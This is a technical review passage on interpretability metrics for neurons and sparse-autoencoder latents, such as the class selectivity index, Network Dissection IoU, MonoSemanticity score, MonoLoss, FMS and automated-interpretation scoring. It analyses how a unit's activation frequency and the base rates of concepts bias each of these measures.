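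Precision tends to favour frequently active units, while the class index favours rarely active ones. Precision covers only the 60 images with the strongest responses, which is every activation for a unit active on exactly 60 images but one in 2,000 for a unit active on 120,000. The remaining activations could be on anything, so frequently active units are judged on a more flattering selection. A unit that responds only to 20 images of one class is at a disadvantage, because 40 of its "strongest" images are ties at zero. Zhou and colleagues did look beyond the top 60 for some units, by testing how well those units located objects in a fully labelled set of images.

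Network Dissection removes most differences in activation frequency by setting each unit's threshold so that its activation exceeds it at 0.5 percent of positions. This strengthens one of Bau and colleagues' main results, that randomly rotating the 256 units of an AlexNet layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 percent. The rotation made each new unit a mixture of the old ones but preserved all the information in the layer. Since the mixtures' thresholds were set the same way, a change in how often units were active cannot explain the drop.

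However, fixing the firing frequency makes the highest possible score depend on the concept's size. A concept that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels can reach an IoU of 1, but one that covers 5 percent can reach only 0.10, because even a unit that highlights only pixels inside the concept covers a tenth of its area. Concepts that cover more than 12.5 percent or less than 0.02 percent cannot reach the 0.04 needed to count a unit as a detector. These limits are approximate because the IoU calculation leaves out images without labels of the relevant type.

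The 0.04 cut-off is at least eight times what random overlap would give, but it is a low threshold for calling a unit a detector. For a concept that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, a unit passes even if 92 percent of its highlighted area lies outside the concept.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared scores of all three kinds by corrupting the labels. In one test they deleted a random half of a concept's labels, and in another they added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound score should fall in both tests. The share of strongest activations that carry the concept, which is the same measure as Zhou and colleagues' precision, never fell when they added false labels. The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept fell for only 60 percent of units when they deleted true labels. IoU fell for more than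 90 percent of units in both tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 0.1 percent of inputs, and a unit's activation is 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. Deleting the label from half of those inputs moves them into the unlabeled group, which makes up about 99.9 percent of the data, so they barely raise its average. The difference between the two groups' averages falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The same dilution allows a unit that responds to 53 classes to score 0.90 on the class selectivity index.

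### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues compared selectivity measures using 721,536 photographs, all of which AlexNet had classified correctly. Of the 2,239 fc7 units they recorded, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so many high index scores, because with this much data, a unit that switched on and off at random would reach 0.9 only if it were active on about a hundred images or fewer. A more likely cause is that the units have real but broad preferences, spread over dozens of classes.

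Their strictest continuous measure is recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image outside the class. A grandmother cell would score 1. The best unit in the three layers scored 0.08, for Monarch butterflies, despite a precision of 0.97 and a class index of 0.90.

That 0.08 depends on the unit's strongest response to any of about 720,000 other images, so it falls as the test set grows. Suppose a unit's responses to Monarchs and to other images follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the Monarch average is 3.36 standard deviations higher. With 720,000 other images, recall at perfect precision would typically be 8 percent. With 10,000, it would be about a third. In both cases, a threshold halfway between the averages would correctly classify more than 95 percent of each group. A unit that scores 0.08 is not a grandmother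 cell, but it may still separate the classes well.

Gale and colleagues' main example, unit 1199 in layer fc6, also responds most strongly to Monarchs. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show a Monarch. Its precision is therefore 0.98, which makes it a Monarch detector by Zhou and colleagues' standard of 0.75. Its class selectivity index is 0.92 and its average activation for Monarchs is 39.2, which together imply an average of about 1.6 for everything else.

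But the data set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so the 59 are only 5 percent of them. Activations for the others are spread over the unit's whole range, from its maximum of 95 down to zero, and 72 Monarchs do not activate it at all. The unit is also active to some degree on about 17 percent of all images, or roughly a hundred other images for each Monarch.

Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate (the share of other images above the threshold). The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82. They report that more than 99 percent of the images above the chosen threshold were false alarms, which they treat as strong evidence against calling the unit a detector.

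The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. An informedness of 0.82 means that the false-positive rate cannot exceed 18 percent, even with a perfect hit rate. The unit is silent for 72 Monarchs, so the hit rate cannot exceed 94 percent, which lowers the limit on the false-positive rate to about 12 percent. The 99 percent figure is the share of above-threshold images that are not Monarchs, and it is high mainly because Monarchs make up only 0.17 percent of the data. About 12 percent of the 720,295 other images would be roughly 88,000 false positives, far more than the maximum of 1,169 hits. If half the images were Monarchs, only 11 percent of the above-threshold images would be false positives at the same hit rate and false-positive rate.

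The published figure is also slightly too high. The other figures for this unit allow a share of at most 98.7 percent, based on 88,000 false alarms and 1,169 hits. A similar calculation for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, gives a limit of about 98 percent, but the paper again reports more than 99.

Gale and colleagues suggest that a detector should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. Monarchs are so rare in this collection that a unit responding to half of them could respond to no more than 0.09 percent of other images before false alarms outnumbered hits. If Monarchs made up a tenth of the images, the limit would be 5.6 percent. As with the rare-concept alarm described earlier, the stricter limit matters for retrieving Monarchs from this collection, but not for a claim about what the unit represents.

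Much of the critique doesn't depend on the base rate. Monarch images that don't activate the unit are evidence against its selectivity in any data set, and the threshold that gives a precision of 0.98 misses 95 percent of the class. Precision and the class index also correlated at only 0.38 across units. The fc6 unit with the highest index, 0.93, had only one image of its top class among the 100 images that activated it most strongly.

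The base rate matters again in Gale and colleagues' test of 49 units that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of Bau and colleagues' work, had identified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 photographs, including 300 from three bus classes. For every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were not labelled as buses, which they take as a sign of poor specificity. But with a base rate of 0.3 percent, a unit with 53 buses among its top 100 images has 177 times as many as expected by chance. Each photograph also has only one label, so a street scene that includes a bus can count as an error.

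Other bus units did much worse. In the GoogLeNet network, the unit with the highest overlap score for buses had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. This is more likely when few images show buses, but a unit that responded more strongly to buses than to anything else would still have had some in its top 100.

### Differences of means in language models

Studies of language models still rank units by comparing class averages, often without normalizing the difference. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scores a latent by taking its mean activation in one language and subtracting the average of its means in nine others. If the latent is silent in the other languages, its score is how often it activates multiplied by its average strength when active. A latent active on 1 percent of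 French tokens therefore scores a tenth as much as an equally strong one active on 10 percent, even if both respond only to French. The class selectivity index, by contrast, would give both latents the maximum score of 1.

Ranking latents by the raw difference can also select ones that several languages share. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the latent ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish. Removing the top French latents harmed the model's Spanish in some layers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to this overlap. But removing a language's top two latents generally harmed that language far more than the others. This is good evidence that the method finds latents that matter for a language, but not that it finds the most specific ones.

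*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses a similar difference but ranks latents by its absolute size, so a latent that is unusually inactive in the target language can also rank highly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses a difference of means to choose latents for a classifier that monitors a model's activity. Favoring latents that fire often and strongly does less harm there, because the classifier has to work on ordinary inputs and its latents don't need to be monosemantic.

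*A Universal Vibe?* subtracts activation frequencies instead of mean activations, which removes the effect of activation strength. Its English results show how much the choice of formula still matters. The first three latents below come from the paper, and the fourth is hypothetical. The last two columns treat each latent as either on or off. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

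| Latent | Active in slang | Active in literal text | Difference (points) | Class selectivity index | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% | 7.8% | 52.1 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| 7697 | 36.0% | 17.3% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 88782 | 17.3% | 0.3% | 17.0 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Rare latent | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The paper ranks latent 7697 fourth and latent 88782 ninth, yet 7697 is only about twice as common in slang as in literal text, while 88782 is nearly 60 times as common in slang. The class index reverses their order and ranks the rare latent first, no matter how few activations its score is based on.

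Dividing by the standard deviation, as Cohen's d does, removes the effect of strength but not that of frequency. For an on-off latent that is active on a fraction f of the target inputs and never on the others,

d = √(2f / (1 − f))

with equally large groups. This is 1.41 at f = 0.5 and 0.14 at f = 0.01, although neither latent ever responds to the wrong category. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for neurons related to fear in a model that handles images and text, uses Cohen's d as one of several selectors. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) does something similar with latents, but compares matched texts in two languages and divides the average difference by its variability. It can also exclude latents whose differences change a lot when the same content appears as bullet points or code-like text. That check addresses a separate confound, and it could remove latents that are really responding to punctuation.

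*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses a standardised difference to decide which neurons to delete from a model meant for one task. Neurons that are more active on other tasks become candidates for deletion. The paper takes the absolute value of each activation before averaging, so a neuron that outputs 3 on the target task and −3 on the others gets a score of zero, even though its sign separates the tasks perfectly.

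Scores based on the strongest responses are also still used. Another selector in *FearCaut-Qwen* counts how often a neuron is among the top 1 percent of its layer for one category, then subtracts the average for the control categories. Because it ranks neurons against each other, a neuron whose outputs are always small can never score above zero, however selective it is. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by how strongly they drive a single neuron. Its score is average precision, which is the precision calculated at each sentence in the list that has the concept, then averaged. Adding a constant to every response or doubling them all doesn't change the order, so it doesn't affect the score. The paper also uses each neuron's value before the activation function, which avoids a long run of ties at zero. But a random neuron's average precision is roughly the share of sentences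 with the concept, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the sentences have the concept and about 50 times chance when 1 percent do.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* labels a latent by giving a language model ten documents that activate it and ten that don't. The second ten can show that a label is too broad, but only if some of them are closely related to the concept.

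*Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) uses activation frequency itself as the score. It counts how often each neuron's activation is positive on a particular kind of prompt, such as one with examples in several languages. It then calls the neurons with the highest counts specialised for that kind of prompt. A neuron that was positive on every token would rank at the top for every kind of prompt.

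## Monosemanticity scores for sparse autoencoder features

The scores in the previous section test a unit against predefined categories. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several scores for SAE latents. Some measure how similar the inputs that activate a latent are to each other, so they need no labels. Others measure how well a latent's activations separate labelled concepts. Rare activation makes it easier for a latent to score high on similarity but harder to score high on separation.

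### Similarity among activating images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), introduced the MonoSemanticity score, or MS. It takes a unit's activations on N images and an embedding of each image, which is a vector that a separate image encoder produces. The activations are first rescaled so that the unit's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Then

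MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where aᵢ is the rescaled activation on image i, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images i and j (1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and both sums run over all pairs of different images. The result is an average similarity in which a pair counts for more if both images activate the unit strongly.

To test the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues had 71 online workers compare 1,000 pairs of units. For each pair, three workers saw the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and picked the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with MS in 83 percent of cases. Agreement was 57 percent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. Because the workers saw only the top 16 images for each unit, the study provides little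 evidence about whether the score handles weaker activations correctly.

For an on-off unit, MS is the unweighted average similarity among the images that activate it. If the unit is active on every image except one, MS is almost exactly the average similarity of the whole data set. If it is active on only two images, MS is the similarity of that pair, and if it is active on one, there are no pairs to average. A unit with the same output for every image has no score, because the rescaling divides by zero.

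A unit that is active at random has the same expected monosemanticity score (MS) however often it is active, equal to the data set's average similarity between images. By contrast, kurtosis and the class selectivity index both rise when random activity becomes rarer. MS does vary more around its expected value when the unit is active less often. Fifty active images form 1,225 pairs, so chance similarities mostly average out, but two images form only one pair, which may happen to be two photographs of the same animal.

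The data set's average similarity depends heavily on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* measured it for three models on the same kind of photographs and found 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. MS was also lowest with DINOv3 and highest with CLIP, whichever model's latents were scored. A score of 0.5 would therefore be high with DINOv3 but no better than chance with CLIP.

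### Very wide autoencoders

Pach and colleagues mainly scored SAEs trained on CLIP's image encoder, with embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The images came from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They mainly compared the best latent with the best original neuron. In CLIP's last layer, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored 0.82 in an SAE with as many latents as the layer has neurons (768) and 1.00 in one with 64 times as many. Both SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that the first group alone can roughly reconstruct the layer's activations.

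The appendix of the preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), also gives the average and the lowest scores:

| Latents | Images that activate an average latent | Lowest MS | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,300 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 | 320 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 12,288 | 80 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 49,152 | 23 | −0.12 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

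The second column is calculated from the reported L0, which stays near 20, and the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. As latents fire less often, the best score rises and the worst falls, while the average ends up lower than it began. Basing each score on fewer images would spread the scores out in the same way.

The lowest scores give an approximate upper limit on how many images determine them. If k images activate a latent equally, their average similarity cannot be below −1/(k − 1), because there is a limit to how far k vectors can all point away from each other. A score of −0.12 therefore requires fewer than ten images. (If activations vary in strength, N times the activity fraction replaces k.) The score of at least one latent in the widest SAE thus depends mainly on a handful of the 50,000 images.

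The perfect scores are also suspicious because they may come from latents that respond to two copies of one photograph. Different photographs of one object rarely have identical embeddings, and the latent that Pach and colleagues show responding to close-ups of koalas scores 0.9. When they repeated the analysis with a CLIP encoder, the best latent reached 1.00 in the same SAEs, although the two encoders otherwise give very different scores. Duplicate photographs would produce this pattern. This explanation is inferred, since the paper does not list the images behind these scores, but it is a good reason not to treat the maximum as a measure of an SAE's quality.

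### Why all the raw neurons score the same

The averages are a better basis for comparing latents with neurons. CLIP's original neurons average 0.0135 in each of the five layers that Pach and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation across neurons of at most 0.0004. Thousands of neurons are unlikely to be equally polysemantic to within a few percent, so the rescaling step is a more likely explanation for the narrow spread.

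If a neuron's outputs over 50,000 images are normally distributed, the lowest will be about 4.2 standard deviations below the mean and the highest about 4.2 above it. Rescaling the outputs to run from 0 to 1 then gives an image with average output a weight of 0.5, and about two-thirds of the images get weights between 0.38 and 0.62. Nearly every pair of images therefore contributes to the score, which is close to the data set's average similarity whatever the neuron responds to.

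MS is therefore unaffected by adding a constant to every response or multiplying them all by a positive number, but it is very sensitive to the lowest response. For example, a unit that outputs 10 on the 1 percent of images that show its concept and 0 on the rest scores 0.6 if the concept's images have an average similarity of 0.6. If one other image drives the unit down to −10, the resting output of 0 gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0, and the score falls to about 0.014. Rolls and Tovee's suggestion of measuring from the lowest response had the same weakness. Latents avoid the problem because their lowest value is also their resting value.

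Lower activation frequency alone, meaning random activity on fewer images, does not explain why latents score higher. Random latents would still average about 0.0135, whereas real latents in the last layer average between 0.12 and 0.23, including 0.13 in the very widest SAEs. In the SAE with 768 latents, about 90 percent of latents outscore the original neurons, while random latents would do so about half the time.

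It is harder to rule out that the latents score well mainly because of their thresholds, in which case neurons with similar thresholds would score about as well. A rough estimate of the threshold's effect assumes that a neuron's outputs are normally distributed and that the average embedding of the images changes in proportion to the output. With raw outputs as weights, the neuron's preference shifts the weighted average embedding by the equivalent of 0.24 standard deviations of output. Counting only the top 2.6 percent of images, which is how often latents in the 768-latent SAE fire on average, would shift it by 2.3. The effect on MS grows with the square of the shift, so the threshold would increase the part of the score that reflects the neuron's preference about a hundredfold.

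The scores of raw neurons differ by only 0.0002 to 0.0004. If that is also the typical size of the preference part, a threshold would add 0.02 to 0.04 and raise the neurons' scores to between 0.03 and 0.05. In the last layer, this is well below the average latent score, which is 0.12 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same width and 0.16 for a Matryoshka SAE. In layer 11, however, those averages are only 0.03 and 0.05, so thresholds could explain most or all of the gain there.

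The estimate could be badly off if the images that activate a neuron most strongly are much more alike than those that activate it moderately strongly, because the assumed proportionality would fail where the estimate depends on it. Applying thresholds to the neurons would settle the question, but the preprint reports no comparison at matched activation frequency in its main text or appendices.

It does vary frequency in one experiment by changing K, the number of latents that may be active on an image. The average MS was 0.37 with K = 1, 0.19 with K = 10, 0.16 with K = 20 and 0.07 with K = 50. The SAEs probably had 768 latents, because the results for K = 20 match those of the SAE of that width. However, the caption gives a width 16 times larger. If the width was 768, an average latent was active on about 60 of the 50,000 images at K = 1 and about 3,300 at K = 50.

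Some of this decline is unavoidable. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a latent active on 3,300 images must respond to at least 66 classes. If images of the same class have a similarity of 0.6 and other pairs 0.013, a latent that responds to every image of one class scores 0.6. With two classes it scores 0.30, with ten 0.07 and with 66 0.02. Real latents score higher because related classes resemble each other and stronger activations count for more. Still, a perfect detector of dogs, which span many classes, will score lower than a perfect detector of koalas, which are one class, although each detector has a single meaning.

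An experiment with wildlife photographs illustrates how a latent's breadth affects its MS. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE whose five nested groups were sized to match the levels of a biological classification, from three kingdoms down to more than a thousand families. Average MS rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, where latents also tended to respond to more closely related species. The first three latents may represent something as broad as a kingdom, so their low scores alone don't show that they are polysemantic.

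The published paper is the better source for the MS formula. The preprint's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would multiply an on-off unit's score by roughly the square of its activation frequency. The reported results don't fit that formula. With typical weights of 0.5, it would give raw neurons scores of about a quarter of the data set's average similarity, and rare latents couldn't score near 1.

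### Training a network to raise its score

A score that compares every pair of images is slow to compute. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found an equivalent that needs only one pass through the data:

MS = (|w|² − v) / (u² − v)

Here u is the sum of a unit's rescaled activations, v is the sum of their squares, and w is the sum of the image embeddings, each scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the unit's activation on that image. For 65,536 images, this reduced the computing time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

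The shortcut makes MS practical to use in training. MonoLoss is 1 minus the average MS of the latents in the current batch of 2,048 images, and training minimises it alongside the usual reconstruction error. In a BatchTopK SAE trained on CLIP, average MS on held-out images rose from 0.36 to 0.51, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. For an image classifier, it rose from 0.25 to 0.65, but reconstruction quality fell more.

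MS doesn't measure how many images of a concept a latent misses. A latent that responds to five koala photographs out of 50 can score as high as one that responds to all 50, or higher if the five are especially alike. Training on MS therefore rewards a latent for dropping its weaker activations, whether or not they fit its concept. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give an example from ResNet-50, which they fine-tuned with and without MonoLoss. Of two units with the same high rank, the one trained without MonoLoss was active on 2,837 images of frogs, ships, aeroplanes and other things, while the one trained with it was active on 73 images, all apparently of horses. The second unit is more coherent, but the paper doesn't report how many images of horses it missed.

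The pressure from MonoLoss also differs between common and rare latents. A latent has a score only if at least two images in a batch activate it. This happens in about 61 percent of batches for a latent that is active on 0.1 percent of images, but in only about 2 percent of batches for one that is active on 0.01 percent. Strong MonoLoss settings can also push latents out of use. In one SAE, nearly 40 percent of latents fell to a score of zero, the value the algorithm assigns when fewer than two images activate a latent.

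Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also report class purity, the share of a latent's active images that belong to its most common class. MonoLoss raised it for all 12 combinations of image encoder and SAE type, in the best case from 0.15 to 0.72. Purity depends more directly than MS on how often a latent is active. With 50 images per class, a latent active on n images cannot have a purity above 50/n, and a latent active on a single image always has a purity of 1.

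The TopK SAEs offer a partial control for this, because exactly 64 of their 8,192 latents are active on each image with or without MonoLoss. Purity still rose, from 0.16 to 0.25 for CLIP and from 0.13 to 0.43 for the supervised classifier, so a drop in total activity cannot be the cause. But the activity could have become less evenly distributed across latents. The average latent in these SAEs is active on about 390 images, and a latent active on that many images can have a purity of at most 0.13. An average purity of 0.43 is possible only if at least a third of the active latents are active on fewer images. The paper gives no results for latents matched on activation frequency, so the share of the improvement that comes from cleaner concepts remains unknown.

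### Overlap with other latents

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* proposes an alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, to avoid the dependence on an image encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, where a latent is active if it is above its own average in the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. A latent's score is the average similarity between the images that activate it.

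Adding a constant to a latent's activations or multiplying them by a positive number changes its threshold in the same way, so neither affects the score. Very frequent and very rare firing affect this score as they affect MS. A latent active on every image gets the average overlap of the whole data set, and one active on only two images gets the overlap of that pair.

The score also depends on L0, the number of latents active per image. All images that activate a given latent share at least that latent. If two images each have L active latents and share only this one, their overlap is 1/(2L − 1), which is 0.053 for L = 10 and 0.008 for L = 64. The minimum overlap is therefore higher for an SAE with fewer active latents per image. The paper reports that TopK SAEs with K = 10 score significantly higher than those with larger K, and some of that difference follows from the formula.

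The same problem affects the paper's practical test, which deleted the latents most relevant to a class and measured how much this reduced a simple classifier's ability to recognise the class. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, the average Tversky score correlated at 0.86 with the reduction from deleting four latents, compared with 0.65 for MS. For DINOv3, MS did slightly better. But the SAEs differed in K, and if only ten latents are active on an image, four of them are a large part of its representation. A small K could therefore raise both the score and the reduction. Comparing SAEs with the same K would remove this confound.

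### Finding a labelled concept in one latent

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single latent represents a given concept. Its Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses decision trees trained on texts with and without the concept. A tree classifies a text through a series of checks on whether a latent's activation exceeds some threshold. The score combines three results.

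The *capacity* c is the accuracy of the best single latent. The *local* score is 2(c − c′), where c′ is the accuracy of the next-best latent after removal of the best one. The *global* score is 1 minus the average improvement in accuracy as the tree grows deeper and uses more latents. Then

FMS = c × (local + global) / 2

A concept gets a score of 1 if one latent identifies it perfectly and the others are no use at all.

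Härle and colleagues used the score to compare an ordinary SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B with a guided one, which they had trained to assign particular latents to labelled concepts. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 types of private information, such as names and telephone numbers. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.27 and the guided one 0.52. Some of that difference is expected, because the guided SAE was trained on the same kind of labels that the score uses.

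The ordinary SAE's FMS of 0.27 is barely above 0.25, the score of an SAE whose latents carry no information about a concept that appears in half the texts. In that case, every tree has an accuracy of 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because extra latents bring no improvement. The ordinary SAE scored this low even though its best latents had an average accuracy of 0.70. An SAE with informative latents can even score below 0.25. If its two best latents each reach an accuracy of 0.60 and deeper trees average 0.95, FMS is 0.20.

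The range of possible scores depends on how common the concept is. If only 10 percent of texts have the concept, always guessing "no" is 90 percent accurate, so useless latents score 0.45 and a perfect latent scores 0.60. At a base rate of 1 percent, those scores become 0.495 and 0.51. This probably doesn't affect the published results, since accuracy in them falls to 50 percent once the informative latents are removed, as it would with balanced classes. But the example program on the project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* uses plain accuracy and doesn't balance the labels, so anyone who runs it on a rare concept will get a high score for almost any SAE.

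Activation frequency affects accuracy in the opposite way to how it affects MS. If a latent exceeds its threshold on a fraction f of a balanced set of texts, its accuracy is at most 0.5 + f, or 1.5 − f if f is above one half. Accuracy is therefore close to chance for latents that are almost never or almost always active. The ordinary SAE's average accuracy of 0.70 requires latents that exceed their thresholds on at least 20 percent of the texts, and the guided SAE's 0.86 requires at least 36 percent. A latent that responded only to the word "thou" might have a clear meaning, but it would score poorly as a detector of Shakespearean style because most lines don't contain that word.

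A low FMS can thus mean that an SAE has divided a concept among several narrow latents, each of which may be monosemantic. A high FMS doesn't rule out other meanings. If a latent responded to both toxic text and Korean, the score would reveal this only if the test set included Korean. The paper's main text doesn't compare latents of equal activation frequency. It also doesn't compare latents with raw neurons, so its results don't show whether SAEs improve on the neurons they decompose. Adding a constant to a latent's activations or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the score, because the trees choose their thresholds to fit the data. The example program measures accuracy on texts the trees weren't trained on, which helps prevent rare latents from scoring well because they fit the training texts by luck.

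### Distance between activation distributions

Another score that needs labels uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For a unit whose activations follow distribution P on one concept and Q on another, it is

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy in bits. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Each concept gets equal weight, so base rates have no effect on the true value. Adding a constant or rescaling doesn't change it either, provided that the bins used to estimate the distributions move with the data.

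If a latent is on for a fraction h of one concept's inputs and never on for the other's, the divergence is close to h/2 when h is small. The next table compares three scores for such a latent, assuming that the concept's inputs have an average similarity of 0.6 and that no other latent carries information about the concept. Under these assumptions, FMS equals (1 + h)²/4.

| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the latent | Expected MS | FMS | Jensen-Shannon distance |
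|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The latent never responds to anything else in any of the four rows. MS is the same for all of them, while the other two scores fall almost to the values of a useless latent. Neither behaviour is wrong in itself, but two researchers using different scores could rank the same latents in opposite orders and both call the result monosemanticity.

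A unit can also have a high Jensen-Shannon distance while responding to several concepts. If a neuron always outputs about 2 for koalas and about 8 for hockey, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1. Someone who knows the two ranges can tell from the output which concept is present, but the neuron is still polysemantic by the usual definition. Like the overlap method for language neurons described earlier, the approach is of little use for latents that are almost always at zero.

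Whether a neuron with separate ranges should count as monosemantic depends on how the term is defined. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that many current criteria either give only inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Its definition includes two criteria. The unit must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The neuron for koalas and hockey would probably fail the second test, since describing its two ranges separately explains more than describing them together.

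Small samples inflate the Jensen-Shannon distance for the same reason they inflate Skaggs information. With n inputs per concept and B occupied bins, a unit with no preference has an expected divergence of about (B − 1)/(4n ln 2). With 100 inputs and 20 bins this is 0.07 bits, or a distance of about 0.26, which is more than the true distance for the perfectly specific latent in the 10 percent row. The bias mostly raises neurons' scores, because their varied outputs fill many bins, while nearly all of a rare latent's activations fall in the bin at zero. If latents still separate concepts better than neurons on this score, their lower activation frequency probably isn't the reason.

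## Scoring a unit by how well a description predicts it

Most latents in a language model have no ready-made label to check against, so researchers ask one language model to describe what activates a latent and a second to predict from that description when the latent will be active. Better predictions give a higher score. This procedure, called automated interpretation, is now the usual way to compare the interpretability of SAEs. Activation frequency affects the score mainly through the choice of test passages.

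### From activations to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and its SAE and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and the explainer generated a description. One latent responded to phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return. Finally, a scorer model used the description to make predictions about other passages.

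The oldest way to score the predictions is simulation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer predicts how active the unit will be on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test only a few passages, some with the unit's strongest activations and some chosen at random.

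Paulo and colleagues proposed two scores that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers from the scorer. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent. A description can do well on one and worse on the other. Suppose a latent responds to the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description mentions only the word. The description could do well on fuzzing if the incorrect marks fall on other words, but it would do worse on detection if the test included passages that use "bank" in the financial sense.

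Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. Across 81 descriptions, fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the human scale ran only from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation, so raters could not penalise a description for also fitting passages where the latent is inactive.

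### Equal numbers of active and inactive passages

Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. Suppose a description fits 90 of the active passages and 5 of the inactive ones. Its precision, the share of fitting passages that activate the latent, is then 90 out of 95, or about 95 percent.

Now suppose the latent is active in 0.1 percent of ordinary passages. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate it, and the description fits 90 of them. It also fits 4,995 of the other 99,900, so its precision is 1.8 percent. The table shows how three scores for the same description depend on how common active passages are. The correlation treats the latent and the prediction as on or off.

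| Share of passages that are active | Precision | Correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy of a description that fits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

At natural frequencies, precision and correlation give higher scores to frequently active units. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare ones, because a description that never fits anything scores higher than a fairly good one. A balanced test removes both problems but hides how broad the description is. The description in the example fits about 5 percent of all text, while the latent is active in 0.1 percent, so the description is about 50 times too broad. Low precision is therefore a fair criticism of the description as an account of what activates the latent.

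A hundred inactive passages are too few to detect this kind of error reliably. For a precision of at least 50 percent, the description can match at most 0.09 percent of inactive passages. Showing this at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 3,300 inactive passages with no false matches.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives the judge only four active and four inactive passages per latent. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that the description fits and the share of inactive passages that it correctly excludes. A description that fits every passage scores 0, as does one that fits none. But a description that fits 5 percent of inactive passages in general has an 81 percent chance of correctly excluding all four.

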